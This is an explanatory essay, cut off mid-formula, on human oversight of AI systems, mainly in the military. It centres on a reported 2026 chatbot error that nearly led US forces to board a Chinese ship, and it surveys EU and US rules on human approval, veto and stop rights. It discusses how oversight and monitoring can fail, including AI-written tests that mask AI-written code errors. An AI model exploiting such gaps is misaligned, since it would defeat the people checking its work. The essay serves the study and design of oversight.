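# Human oversight and decision rights over AI systems, and whether operators can check the outputs in time

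## What oversight, decision rights and evaluability mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does or produces and have the power to correct, refuse or stop it. Lawmakers and standards bodies rely heavily on the idea. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) find it in the European Union's AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST. They worry that such texts turn a vague term into a legal duty.

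The terms "decision right" and "evaluability" make "oversight" less vague. A decision right is the recognised authority to make, approve, veto, stop or restart a given kind of action. Evaluability is how well a given operator, with given information and time, can tell a correct output from a wrong one. The operator is whoever receives the output and must accept it, reject it or pass it on. An organisation can create a decision right with a memo, but evaluability takes more work, and the organisation may discover only in an emergency that its operators cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

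### The false report on a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes such an emergency. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications) from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and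 sent it out. The report circulated, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the identification came from a chatbot and was wrong, and the operation stopped.

All of this comes from unnamed CNN sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's request for comment. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Fewer described the most dramatic details. According to tv3.lt's Lithuanian retelling, *JAV vos neišprovokavo karo su Kinija*, two sources described the boarding party and two described the aircraft, with one source describing both. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's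 risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that outsiders do not know exactly how the analyst used the tool or how the error was discovered.

The retellings also disagree about how the chatbot got the signals intelligence, which affects how easily the report could have been checked. In most, the chatbot drew on the material itself. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it in. An analyst who supplied the intercepts could have reread them. If the chatbot fetched them, the analyst may never have seen them, and anyone checking the report would first have had to find out what they were. A record of the report's provenance would settle this, by showing which sources and which steps, human or machine, produced each piece of information in it.

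Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. The pace of the work may make this worse. According to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian version of the story, some intelligence officials told CNN that the tools put analysts under pressure to produce and share work faster, and several sources said that young analysts in particular trust the tools too readily.

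The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* offers a more relaxed reading, concluding that the error only wasted some resources because officials caught it in time. Whether that is reassuring depends on why they checked. If a rule required a second check before any boarding, oversight worked, though rather late. But if someone simply had a doubt, the next mistaken report may go unquestioned. The public account does not establish which happened, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

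An error rate can't be estimated from one near miss either. A source told CNN that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, but didn't say how many. TechRadar cites the department's figure that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, with tens of millions of prompts in five months. It is not known whether the analyst was one of them. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that intelligence experts told CNN the government has no single set of standards for verifying what such tools produce.

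### How a command chain divides a decision

A single report could set aircraft moving because of how armed forces divide the work of deciding. Command and control is the arrangement of people, orders, information and communications through which an organisation directs its forces or operations. A commander has the authority to give orders and is responsible for the result. Since no commander can look at everything, a staff gathers information, assesses it and drafts the options. Operators, at a console or in a cockpit, handle the systems, carry out orders and report back. Standing orders settle recurring cases in advance, so people lower down can act without asking each time. The rules of engagement, which set out when and how troops may use force, cover many of these cases. As information travels up and orders travel down, people at most points work from a summary that somebody else wrote.

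"Kill chain" is the military's name for the sequence from finding a target to acting against it. US forces usually list six steps: find, fix (establish exactly where and what it is), track, target (choose the means and get approval), engage, and assess the result. Boarding a ship follows much the same sequence, even if nobody fires. An error at "find" or "fix" carries into every later step unless someone goes back and checks.

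In the ship case, the raw intelligence came from Hawaii, the analyst belonged to another headquarters, and the ship was in the Middle East. A standard report lets people so far apart act together. Its format also implies that somebody has done the usual work on the contents, but here a machine had produced the format as well.

### Authority, checking and time

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone exceeded their authority. They do not name who ordered the preparations or who halted them, but the military treated the operation as properly ordered, and those who stopped it evidently had the authority to do so. The analyst had no right to send anyone aboard a ship, or any other decision right over the operation. But the analyst's report determined what everyone above believed about the cargo, which gave the analyst a good part of the real authority, meaning effective control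 over the decision.

Whether the report could be checked is a separate question, and the answer depends on the person. Officials who looked beyond the document found the mistake, so the report was evaluable for someone with the right access and a reason to look. A member of the boarding party almost certainly could not have checked it. Commanders could presumably have asked for the underlying intelligence, but they had no particular reason to, because the document was formatted like any other, according to The Maritime Executive.

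The decision window is the time between the first sign that a decision is needed and the last moment when that decision can still have an effect. Here it opened when the report arrived and closed when the first armed American stepped on board, or perhaps earlier, if the Chinese crew had seen the aircraft and called for help. Nobody has published how long the window lasted, but officials found the error just before it closed. If the report had concerned a missile in flight, the same officials with the same access would probably have found the error too late.

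Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for failing another. A commander with full authority and a whole day to decide will still approve a false report if they cannot get the evidence. A junior officer who sees the mistake at once can do little about it without the right to halt anything or anyone to call. Most rules about human oversight deal with authority, which is the easiest of the three conditions to write down.

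### Oversight as against control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control, terms that are interchangeable in everyday usage, by timing and by place in the organisation. Control comes before or during the action and belongs to operations, such as a limit in the software or an operator who can press stop. Oversight comes after the action, or sits at the level of policy and governance, and includes audits, accident reports, liability, and the right to appeal to a person against an automated judgment. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight finds them, repairs the damage and gives people a reason to prevent the next one. The distinction comes partly from work on company boards, where one definition describes control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", while overseers monitor what others do without doing it themselves.

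In practice, then, oversight cannot prevent harm without some means of control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of anomaly detection, in which software monitors for unusual events and alerts a person. Unless that person can intervene, the alert only records the harm as it happens.

To control a system, somebody must either define in advance what it may do or judge what it does on the spot. Engineers control a fuel injector pump with fixed limits, because the pump runs too fast for anyone to supervise and has few enough possible states to write down. Identifying a ship's cargo from scraps of intelligence can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list beforehand, so control depends on a person's judgement and on what that person can see.

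The border between control and oversight is not sharp. A factory line with a quality inspector at the end can be seen as an automated process with an overseer outside it or as a single system with a person inside, and Manheim and Homewood accept that management decides which. They are not consistent themselves, treating the human in the loop mostly as a form of control but once as "ongoing oversight". In the ordinary, wide sense, human oversight includes both watching and the power to act on what one sees. The distinction is still useful for testing whether the people in any such arrangement can prevent harm or only learn of it. The last-minute look at the ship report was control because it stopped an operation, while an inquiry into how the report came about would be oversight.

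### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The most common labels describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. Under approval before action ("human in the loop"), the system cannot act until a person agrees. Under supervision with veto ("human on the loop"), it acts unless a person intervenes. Under action without supervision ("human out of the loop"), nobody can intervene while the system acts, though people set its limits beforehand and may study the results later.

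The difference between a right of approval and a veto is clearest when the person does nothing. Suppose a bank's software flags a payment as suspicious. If the payment waits until a clerk releases it, the clerk has a right of approval, and the payment stays on hold while the clerk is away. If it goes through after ten minutes unless the clerk objects, the clerk has a veto, and the clerk's absence counts as consent.

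The labels specify who can block an action and what happens by default, but not whether that person will block the right actions. That depends on what the person sees, how well they know the subject, how many other cases are waiting, and what consequences they would face for refusing. "In the loop" describes both someone who clears several hundred recommendations an hour and someone who spends a day on one with the source documents open. The labels also don't rank arrangements by safety. An expert who has a veto and sees the raw data may well catch more errors than someone who must approve each action but sees only the machine's conclusion.

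Manheim and Homewood describe the worst version, in which a person has to approve a result that the computation has already fixed. This puts a "veneer of human oversight" over a process that is effectively automatic. They want anyone who relies on a human in the loop to design for it and to give a substantive argument that the system, as built, gives that person effective control. They do not conclude that the human is useless. Much current practice seems to fall short of their standard. One source familiar with US military policy told CNN that there is no real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

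The ship operation had a human in the loop at every step. A person wrote the chatbot query, a person sent the report, and other people decided to act on it and prepared to board. The chatbot could not carry out the boarding itself. An audit that checked only whether humans were in the loop would have passed the operation.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had finer scales than these long before chatbots. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, set out ten levels of automation. In the version that later writers usually cite, the computer gives no help at level 1. It lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7 upwards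 it acts by itself. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so only on request at level 8 and only if the computer so decides at level 9, and never does so at level 10. Approval before action is level 5 on this scale, and supervision with veto is level 6.

A single scale rates a system as if there were only one thing to automate. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. For instance, a hospital monitor may collect and interpret a patient's readings on its own but leave the doctor to choose and give the treatment.

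The four stages show what the loop labels miss in the case of the ship. The chatbot did much of the gathering and, it seems, nearly all of the analysis that counted, while people did all of the choosing and acting. But by the time the choice reached a commander, the question had become what to do about a ship with nuclear weapons components on board, and interception may have been a sensible answer to that. Reviewers who looked only at the choice would have weighed the risk of a clash with China, the law and the readiness of the boarding party, and could have done so well without finding the earlier error. Bad inputs at the gathering stage can cause the same problem, as outdated data probably did in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

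Levels of autonomy take their idea of a loop from the American military strategist John Boyd, who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Manheim and Homewood object that the levels leave out orienting, which means making sense of what one has observed. In Boyd's own work, this step contains almost all of the complexity. The levels focus on deciding and acting, but the failures that critics report, such as losing track of the situation or misplacing trust, are mostly failures of orientation.

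In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a newer, five-level scale that tries to take this into account. At the two lowest levels, where AI assists or advises, a person makes every decision. At the third, the system carries out limited tasks under a person's supervision. At the top two, people exercise their authority earlier, through design, authorisation and doctrine. The scale is most useful on advisory systems. Annett and Giordano argue that how the machine ranks and frames the options begins to shape the operator's perception before deliberation starts, so the operator chooses from a set the machine has already narrowed. They say that early use in intelligence and surveillance has demonstrated this, but they name no system and give no measurements. The ship case fits their description, but it is only one case.

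A person at the analysis stage can also stop a machine's error from going further. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computerised warning system showed an apparent American missile launch. Petrov had no authority to launch anything or to forbid a launch, but he could pass the warning up or hold it back. He held it back because he believed, correctly, that it was false. Keating considers the analyst's report on the ship a textbook case of the opposite, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence or to miss what it does not flag. That diagnosis goes slightly beyond what is public, since nobody has said what other evidence the analyst had. But Petrov and the analyst had much the same role, since each received a machine's conclusion and reported to superiors who would act on what they were told.

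## Choosing which decisions a person must make

An organisation's list of decisions is more useful if it starts from the system's outputs. A list of only formal decisions would leave out Petrov's and the analyst's, since neither of them formally decided anything. Someone traces each output to the next person or machine that acts on it and records what changes, such as a ship getting a label, a report going to another headquarters or a payment stopping. Each change becomes one entry, worded as an action ("mark this ship as suspect"), because a heading such as "intelligence support" can hide a dozen separate choices.

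The list of decisions should include the cases a system does not flag, which are easy to forget. If software that checks for suspicious payments does not flag a payment, nobody will look at it. The list should also include the system's settings. Somebody chose the score at which the software flags a payment, and that choice affects thousands of cases at once. An engineer may have made it without realising that it was a matter of policy.

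### Five criteria

Severity is the harm that follows if the system is wrong and someone acts on its output. The worst plausible outcome is a better guide to severity than the average one. For example, a chatbot's errors might usually waste an hour of an analyst's time, but can occasionally lead to a boarding party being sent towards a Chinese ship.

Whether an action can be undone depends on who has already relied on it. An analyst can withdraw a report in a minute, but the officers who read it may already have moved aircraft. The list should therefore give the last moment when someone can reverse the action, and name who can do it.

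Who is affected also matters. A software team that lets an AI system rewrite its test scripts suffers most of the harm from a mistake and can switch the system off. A benefits claimant, or a family living beside a naval base, had no say in choosing the system and may never learn that it exists.

A fair comparison of the system's error rate with a person's gives both the same cases, information and time, and counts misses and false alarms separately. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 satellite images show a missile launcher. The machine misses 5 launchers and wrongly flags 200 images, while an analyst misses 20 and wrongly flags 50. The machine finds 15 more launchers but also raises 150 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed launcher is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. That is probably true if a false alarm takes an analyst two minutes to check, but probably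 false if it leads to the bombing of a lorry. With these error rates, the machine should therefore sort the images but not choose what to bomb.

Questions of law or morals may have no agreed right answer, and then nobody can count errors. An essay in War on the Rocks, a US military affairs outlet, describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser answers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser answers whether they should. The essay gives the hypothetical case of a commander who is responsible for many coalition deaths and is in a compound close to a site of great cultural significance. A strike would be lawful, but he is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end those talks. Then he prepares to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. More accurate identification would not help decide whether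 to strike, because everyone already knows who he is.

It is safer to let some of the five criteria require a human decision regardless of the others. A person should decide if an action is severe and can't be undone, or if it raises a question of law or morals that existing rules leave open. If scores on the five criteria were simply added up, a low error rate could offset a death. All other decisions can go to either the person or the AI system, depending on which makes fewer errors. These criteria don't determine when the person must decide. A commander can judge each action separately or set limits for a whole class of actions beforehand.

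### Four decisions sorted

The table applies the criteria to four decisions that a military headquarters might find on its list.

| | Sorting intelligence | Nominating a target | Approving a strike | Correcting a database entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | Someone overlooks an item | A person or building goes on a target list | Deaths | Usually trivial, unless targeting draws on the entry |
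| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, if the raw material survives | Yes, until the strike | No | Yes, until someone relies on it |
| Who is affected? | Analysts at first | People at or near the place | The same people, and perhaps allies or peace talks | Anyone who relies on the entry |
| Machine against person | Testable on old cases | Testable for identity, less so for military value | Testable for identity, not for proportionality | Testable against the source document |
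| Law or morals | Little | Some | A great deal | Almost none |
| Result | The machine sorts; a person sets the categories and samples the rejects | The machine proposes; a person adopts each nomination | A person decides | The machine corrects; a person confirms any field that feeds targeting |

A machine's target nominations need care even though they can be reversed. A commander can remove a bad target from the list, but the machine has already narrowed the choice, which the War on the Rocks essay calls a "triage trap". Somebody therefore has to check a sample of what the machine left out.

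Correcting a database entry is usually clerical work. On the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The school had once stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images dates the wall separating them to between 2013 and 2016. US investigators concluded that American forces probably fired the missile, but the Pentagon has not released its findings, and it is not publicly known whether AI helped select the target. If an old database entry still marked the building as military, correcting it was the most important decision on the list.

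An entry's place on the list can also change while the software stays the same. Sorting reports for a weekly summary is low-risk, but the risk rises once another headquarters starts using the summary to select targets. Whoever keeps the list has to reclassify the entry when the use changes.

### What European law reserves for people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, already restricts some automated decisions based on their effect on the individual. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by law, and decisions to which the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person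 obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. The right doesn't depend on whether the decision is accurate, so an applicant whom the software correctly refuses a loan also has it.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a clerk sign every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. The court thus looked at who has real authority over the outcome, which can be a supplier that doesn't formally make the decision.

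Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. With one exception, the article leaves others to determine which decisions a person must make.

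The exception is remote biometric identification, for example matching faces in a street camera's footage to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and they err independently, both will accept only one in a hundred. The real gain is smaller because two people looking at the same blurred picture and the same machine score will tend to make the same mistakes. EU or national law may lift the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and authorities have most reason to use such systems in these fields.

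The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their field of use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

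### The Pentagon's rule for AI-written code

The Pentagon instruction "Accelerated Mission Software", in effect since 8 September 2026, bases its requirement for human approval mainly on severity. Harper (2026) quotes its central provisions in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. AI-generated code counts as "unverified input", and developers remain fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. All other AI-generated code must pass the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, but the quoted passages explicitly require a human approver only for the critical functions.

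Separating critical functions from the rest seems sensible. Developers can usually reverse a faulty change to a menu, and a test may catch it first, while a faulty change to a login check can let an intruder in before anyone notices. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the duty of review extends to scripts and automated tests. Reviewing the tests matters because an AI system that wrote both the code and its tests could make the same mistake in each, and the tests would pass. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, so that an investigator can later trace a fault. It also matters who decides which functions are critical, because a developer in a hurry has some reason to decide that a function is not.

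### Directive 3000.09 and its senior review

For weapons, the main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack.

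The two classes of weapon differ in who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. A missile that steers itself to a ship an officer has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches for ships of that type and picks one is autonomous.

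Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Before development, they verify among other things that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends and, if it cannot, break off or request the operator's input. Before fielding, the officials verify that the controls and training have proved adequate and that engineers have shown they can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves.

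Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review because an operator has chosen the target. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they select only equipment as targets and are used either to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, or to protect uncrewed vehicles. The last exemption covers non-lethal weapons that use no physical force, such as jammers, against equipment. In terms of the five criteria, the department relaxes its procedure where a person has already made the choice, or where the target is an object and waiting is dangerous. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

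Critics have focused on the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) regretted that the department had kept the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. The flexibility is useful because the judgement that suits a torpedo may not suit a jammer. But the phrase gives officials little help in working out whether a given arrangement complies. The review helps more, because it requires three named officials to decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

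The directive's limited scope leaves a larger gap. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. This clearly excludes the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, and appears to exclude software that ranks targets for a human planner without being part of a weapon. Of the four decisions in the table, the directive therefore applies mainly to the strike, although the other three shape what the person approving the strike believes.

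### Nuclear weapons

No decision is more severe or harder to undo than the use of nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end their use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement is narrower than the American promise because it does not cover the information a leader would use to decide. It is also a political statement that neither side can enforce.

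The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee has now proposed going beyond a statement of policy. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not take up Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

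Reserving the nuclear launch decision for a person is the easy part, because hardly anyone argues against it. Petrov's false alarm came from a warning system, and a president who launched because of a machine's false warning would comply with the proposed ban and still make a catastrophic mistake. The phrase "informing and executing" at least covers such warnings.

### Rules in motion

Anyone relying on Directive 3000.09 should check that the 2023 text still applies. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in September, and Military Times, covering a congressional hearing that month, still described the 2023 version as the rule. The memorandum holds commanders accountable and requires systems to be "controllable", meaning that people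 can monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It does not require human judgement over the use of force, so the drafters of the update have considerable freedom.

The Senate committee's draft would restrict that freedom. The existing directive requires designers to *allow* people to exercise judgement, whereas the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it, so the duty would apply to what happens in use. The Arms Control Association lists further requirements: operators must be able to supervise, intervene and take manual control, and the system must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also write the existing review process into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to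 keep people in authority over lethal force. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

None of this was law by mid-November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a Congress with little time left after the elections and an uncertain path for the bill. The House and Senate still had to agree on one text, and negotiators often change or drop provisions at that stage.

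International talks move more slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the current mandate, a group of government experts is to work out elements of a possible instrument and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group's draft text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as flexible as the American formula. The experts cannot adopt binding rules, and the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

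### Must a person approve each attack?

Article 36, a British campaign group, has demanded since 2013 that people keep meaningful control over individual attacks. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without such control. The Pentagon claims to meet a similar standard already. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to the Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The quoted statement does not specify which decisions are critical.

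The law of war provides one argument for having a person approve each attack. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and both the harm and the advantage can change within the hour. A person may also notice things that nobody thought to program a machine to detect. The September hearing, before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress, opened with an example from Kirkuk in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, argued on moral grounds in 2013 that a machine that can neither die nor understand death should not have the power to kill people, however accurate it is.

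Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, rejects last-moment human approval as the main safeguard. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They would look at how and when it moves and how close it comes to known threats. Santoro argues that engineers can put these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. He sees no reason why a tired and frightened person should do better than the model when the situation is too new for it.

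Santoro would have people make their decisions earlier. Any system that looks for threats will sometimes miss one and sometimes find one that isn't there, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. How many of each to accept should be settled in doctrine, in law and by political leaders before the fighting starts. Operators would then watch the system as a whole for odd outputs or a drift in its pattern of attacks, and step in when it goes wrong systematically. Santoro thinks people could still be held responsible, because military law already distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence and intent. Courts could apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers.

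His argument is strongest under the condition he states, that the operator has no more information than the system. Ellison had more because he could see a man's face. Novelty also affects soldiers and models differently, since a soldier who does not understand what he sees can wait, while a model may produce a confident answer. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the commission that small changes in the input can substantially change what statistical systems produce. The case of the commander in the compound is also a problem for Santoro, because nobody could have written a secret ceasefire channel into the limits months earlier.

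Monitors also need to see many individual failures before they can detect a systematic one. Suppose a system normally strikes the wrong target 2% of the time and the rate doubles to 4%. By ordinary statistical standards, a monitor would need roughly 400 strikes to be reasonably sure of the change, and about 16 of them would have hit the wrong target. This assumes that someone establishes afterwards what each strike hit. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked at the hearing how far the Pentagon does so for its thousands of strikes. There is reason to doubt that it does, because in May the department's inspector general found that its programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

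Still, Santoro's critics must show that individual approval works better, and a signature is not evidence of that. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission. She doubts that someone supervising several systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. Her objection also applies to Santoro's monitors, though they would not have to judge every case.

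The case for speed is clearest in defence. If missiles are approaching a ship, each second spent waiting for approval endangers the crew, while a false alarm would probably only waste an interceptor. That is the reasoning behind the directive's exemption for defensive weapons. Mistakes can also kill people, as they did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Even so, few people would want a crew to have to approve each interception.

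American doctrine now extends the argument to warfare in general. The revised targeting guidance, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 and Bloomberg reviewed, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The guidance says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

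Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has endorsed part of this reasoning. In a memo of 28 September, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo concerns the paperwork that keeps equipment from the troops, and the department says it doesn't change the rules for operational use. Someone who fully accepts the memo could still want a person to approve each shot.

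Delay has different consequences in an attack. A planned strike on a building can usually wait an hour without anyone on the attacking side dying. The War on the Rocks essay accepts that Western forces must match their adversaries' pace, but warns that strikes which split a coalition or lose a population's cooperation can do more harm than good. It proposes that governments agree now which judgements people must make, and use AI to test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic objections while the commander decides. This might save some time, but the essay reports no test of the idea and concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

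These positions are easier to reconcile when each kind of case is considered separately. For defence against incoming missiles, people should set the system's limits beforehand and keep a veto. For a planned strike on a place where people live, someone should approve the individual attack after seeing evidence that does not come only from the system recommending it. The decision is harder when a target is about to escape, because a strike may kill people now, while waiting may lead to deaths later. Even then, people can settle some questions earlier. In the case of the compound, the commander's superiors knew about the ceasefire talks well before he packed his bags, and could have decided then whether to accept losing him.

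## Assigning the authority to approve, veto, stop and restart

Once an organisation knows which decisions need a person, it has to name who makes each one. A rule that "the commander approves strikes" is incomplete, because somebody also has to propose the target, somebody may object to it, and somebody must be able to call off the aircraft. These are separate decision rights, and different people can hold them.

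The table below assigns these rights for a planned strike on a fixed military compound, in a headquarters where software suggests targets. It loosely follows the American process that former officials describe in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In that process, analysts build target lists long before a war, military lawyers examine the lists, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The assignment of rights is illustrative and does not reproduce any force's actual rules.

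| Action | Proposes | Approves | May veto | May stop | May restart | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a building on the target list | Software or an analyst | Head of targeting | Legal adviser | Any analyst or reviewer with contrary evidence | Head of targeting, after a check against new sources | Head of targeting |
| Order the strike | Strike planner | Commander | The commander's superior | Any reviewer in the last 48 hours | Commander | Commander |
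| Release the weapon | Mission controller | Commander, through the strike order | Aircrew | Aircrew, controller or anyone watching the live picture | Commander | Commander for the order, aircrew for what they could see |
| Change the software or its settings | Supplier or engineers | Official in charge of the system | Test team | Any user | Official in charge, after a test | Official in charge |

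A veto is the right to block an action before it starts, while a right to stop applies to one already under way. In many armed forces the legal adviser only advises, but the table gives the adviser a veto over the target list because a building may stay on the list for years, so a decision about it can wait another week.

### Why many people may stop and few may restart

In the table, many people can stop an action but only one can restart it, because a needless stop usually wastes a few hours, while a mistaken restart can bring back the fault that somebody has just caught.

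Suppose five people watch a system, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous fault. If any of them is allowed to stop it, the chance that someone does is 83%. Now suppose the system has been stopped but the fault remains, and each person has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that engineers have fixed it. If any of them is allowed to restart the system, the chance that someone does is 41%, compared with 10% if only one person is allowed to. Both the 83% and the 41% are probably too high, because they assume that the five people judge independently, and colleagues who share a screen and a boss don't.

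Restarting a system also takes more knowledge than stopping it. A technician can stop one on a suspicion, but whoever restarts it has to know what went wrong, whether the repair worked and what the system left unfinished.

Giving more people the authority to stop a system causes more needless stops. If five people each have an independent 2% chance of stopping it needlessly on a given day, it will halt on nearly one day in ten. A targeting staff can tolerate that, but a ship under missile attack can't, so fewer people should be able to switch off its defences. People also have to feel free to use their authority, and an analyst will hesitate to halt an operation if the last one who did so was reprimanded.

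### How a busy superior loses the decision

The table shows who has formal authority, the right to decide. Real authority may lie elsewhere, and two economists, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of how the two come apart. A superior has the right to choose a project. A subordinate investigates the options and recommends one, and the superior can investigate them too. Each of them learns either everything about the options or nothing. The superior's expected payoff is

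E·B + (1−E)·e·α·B − c(E)

where

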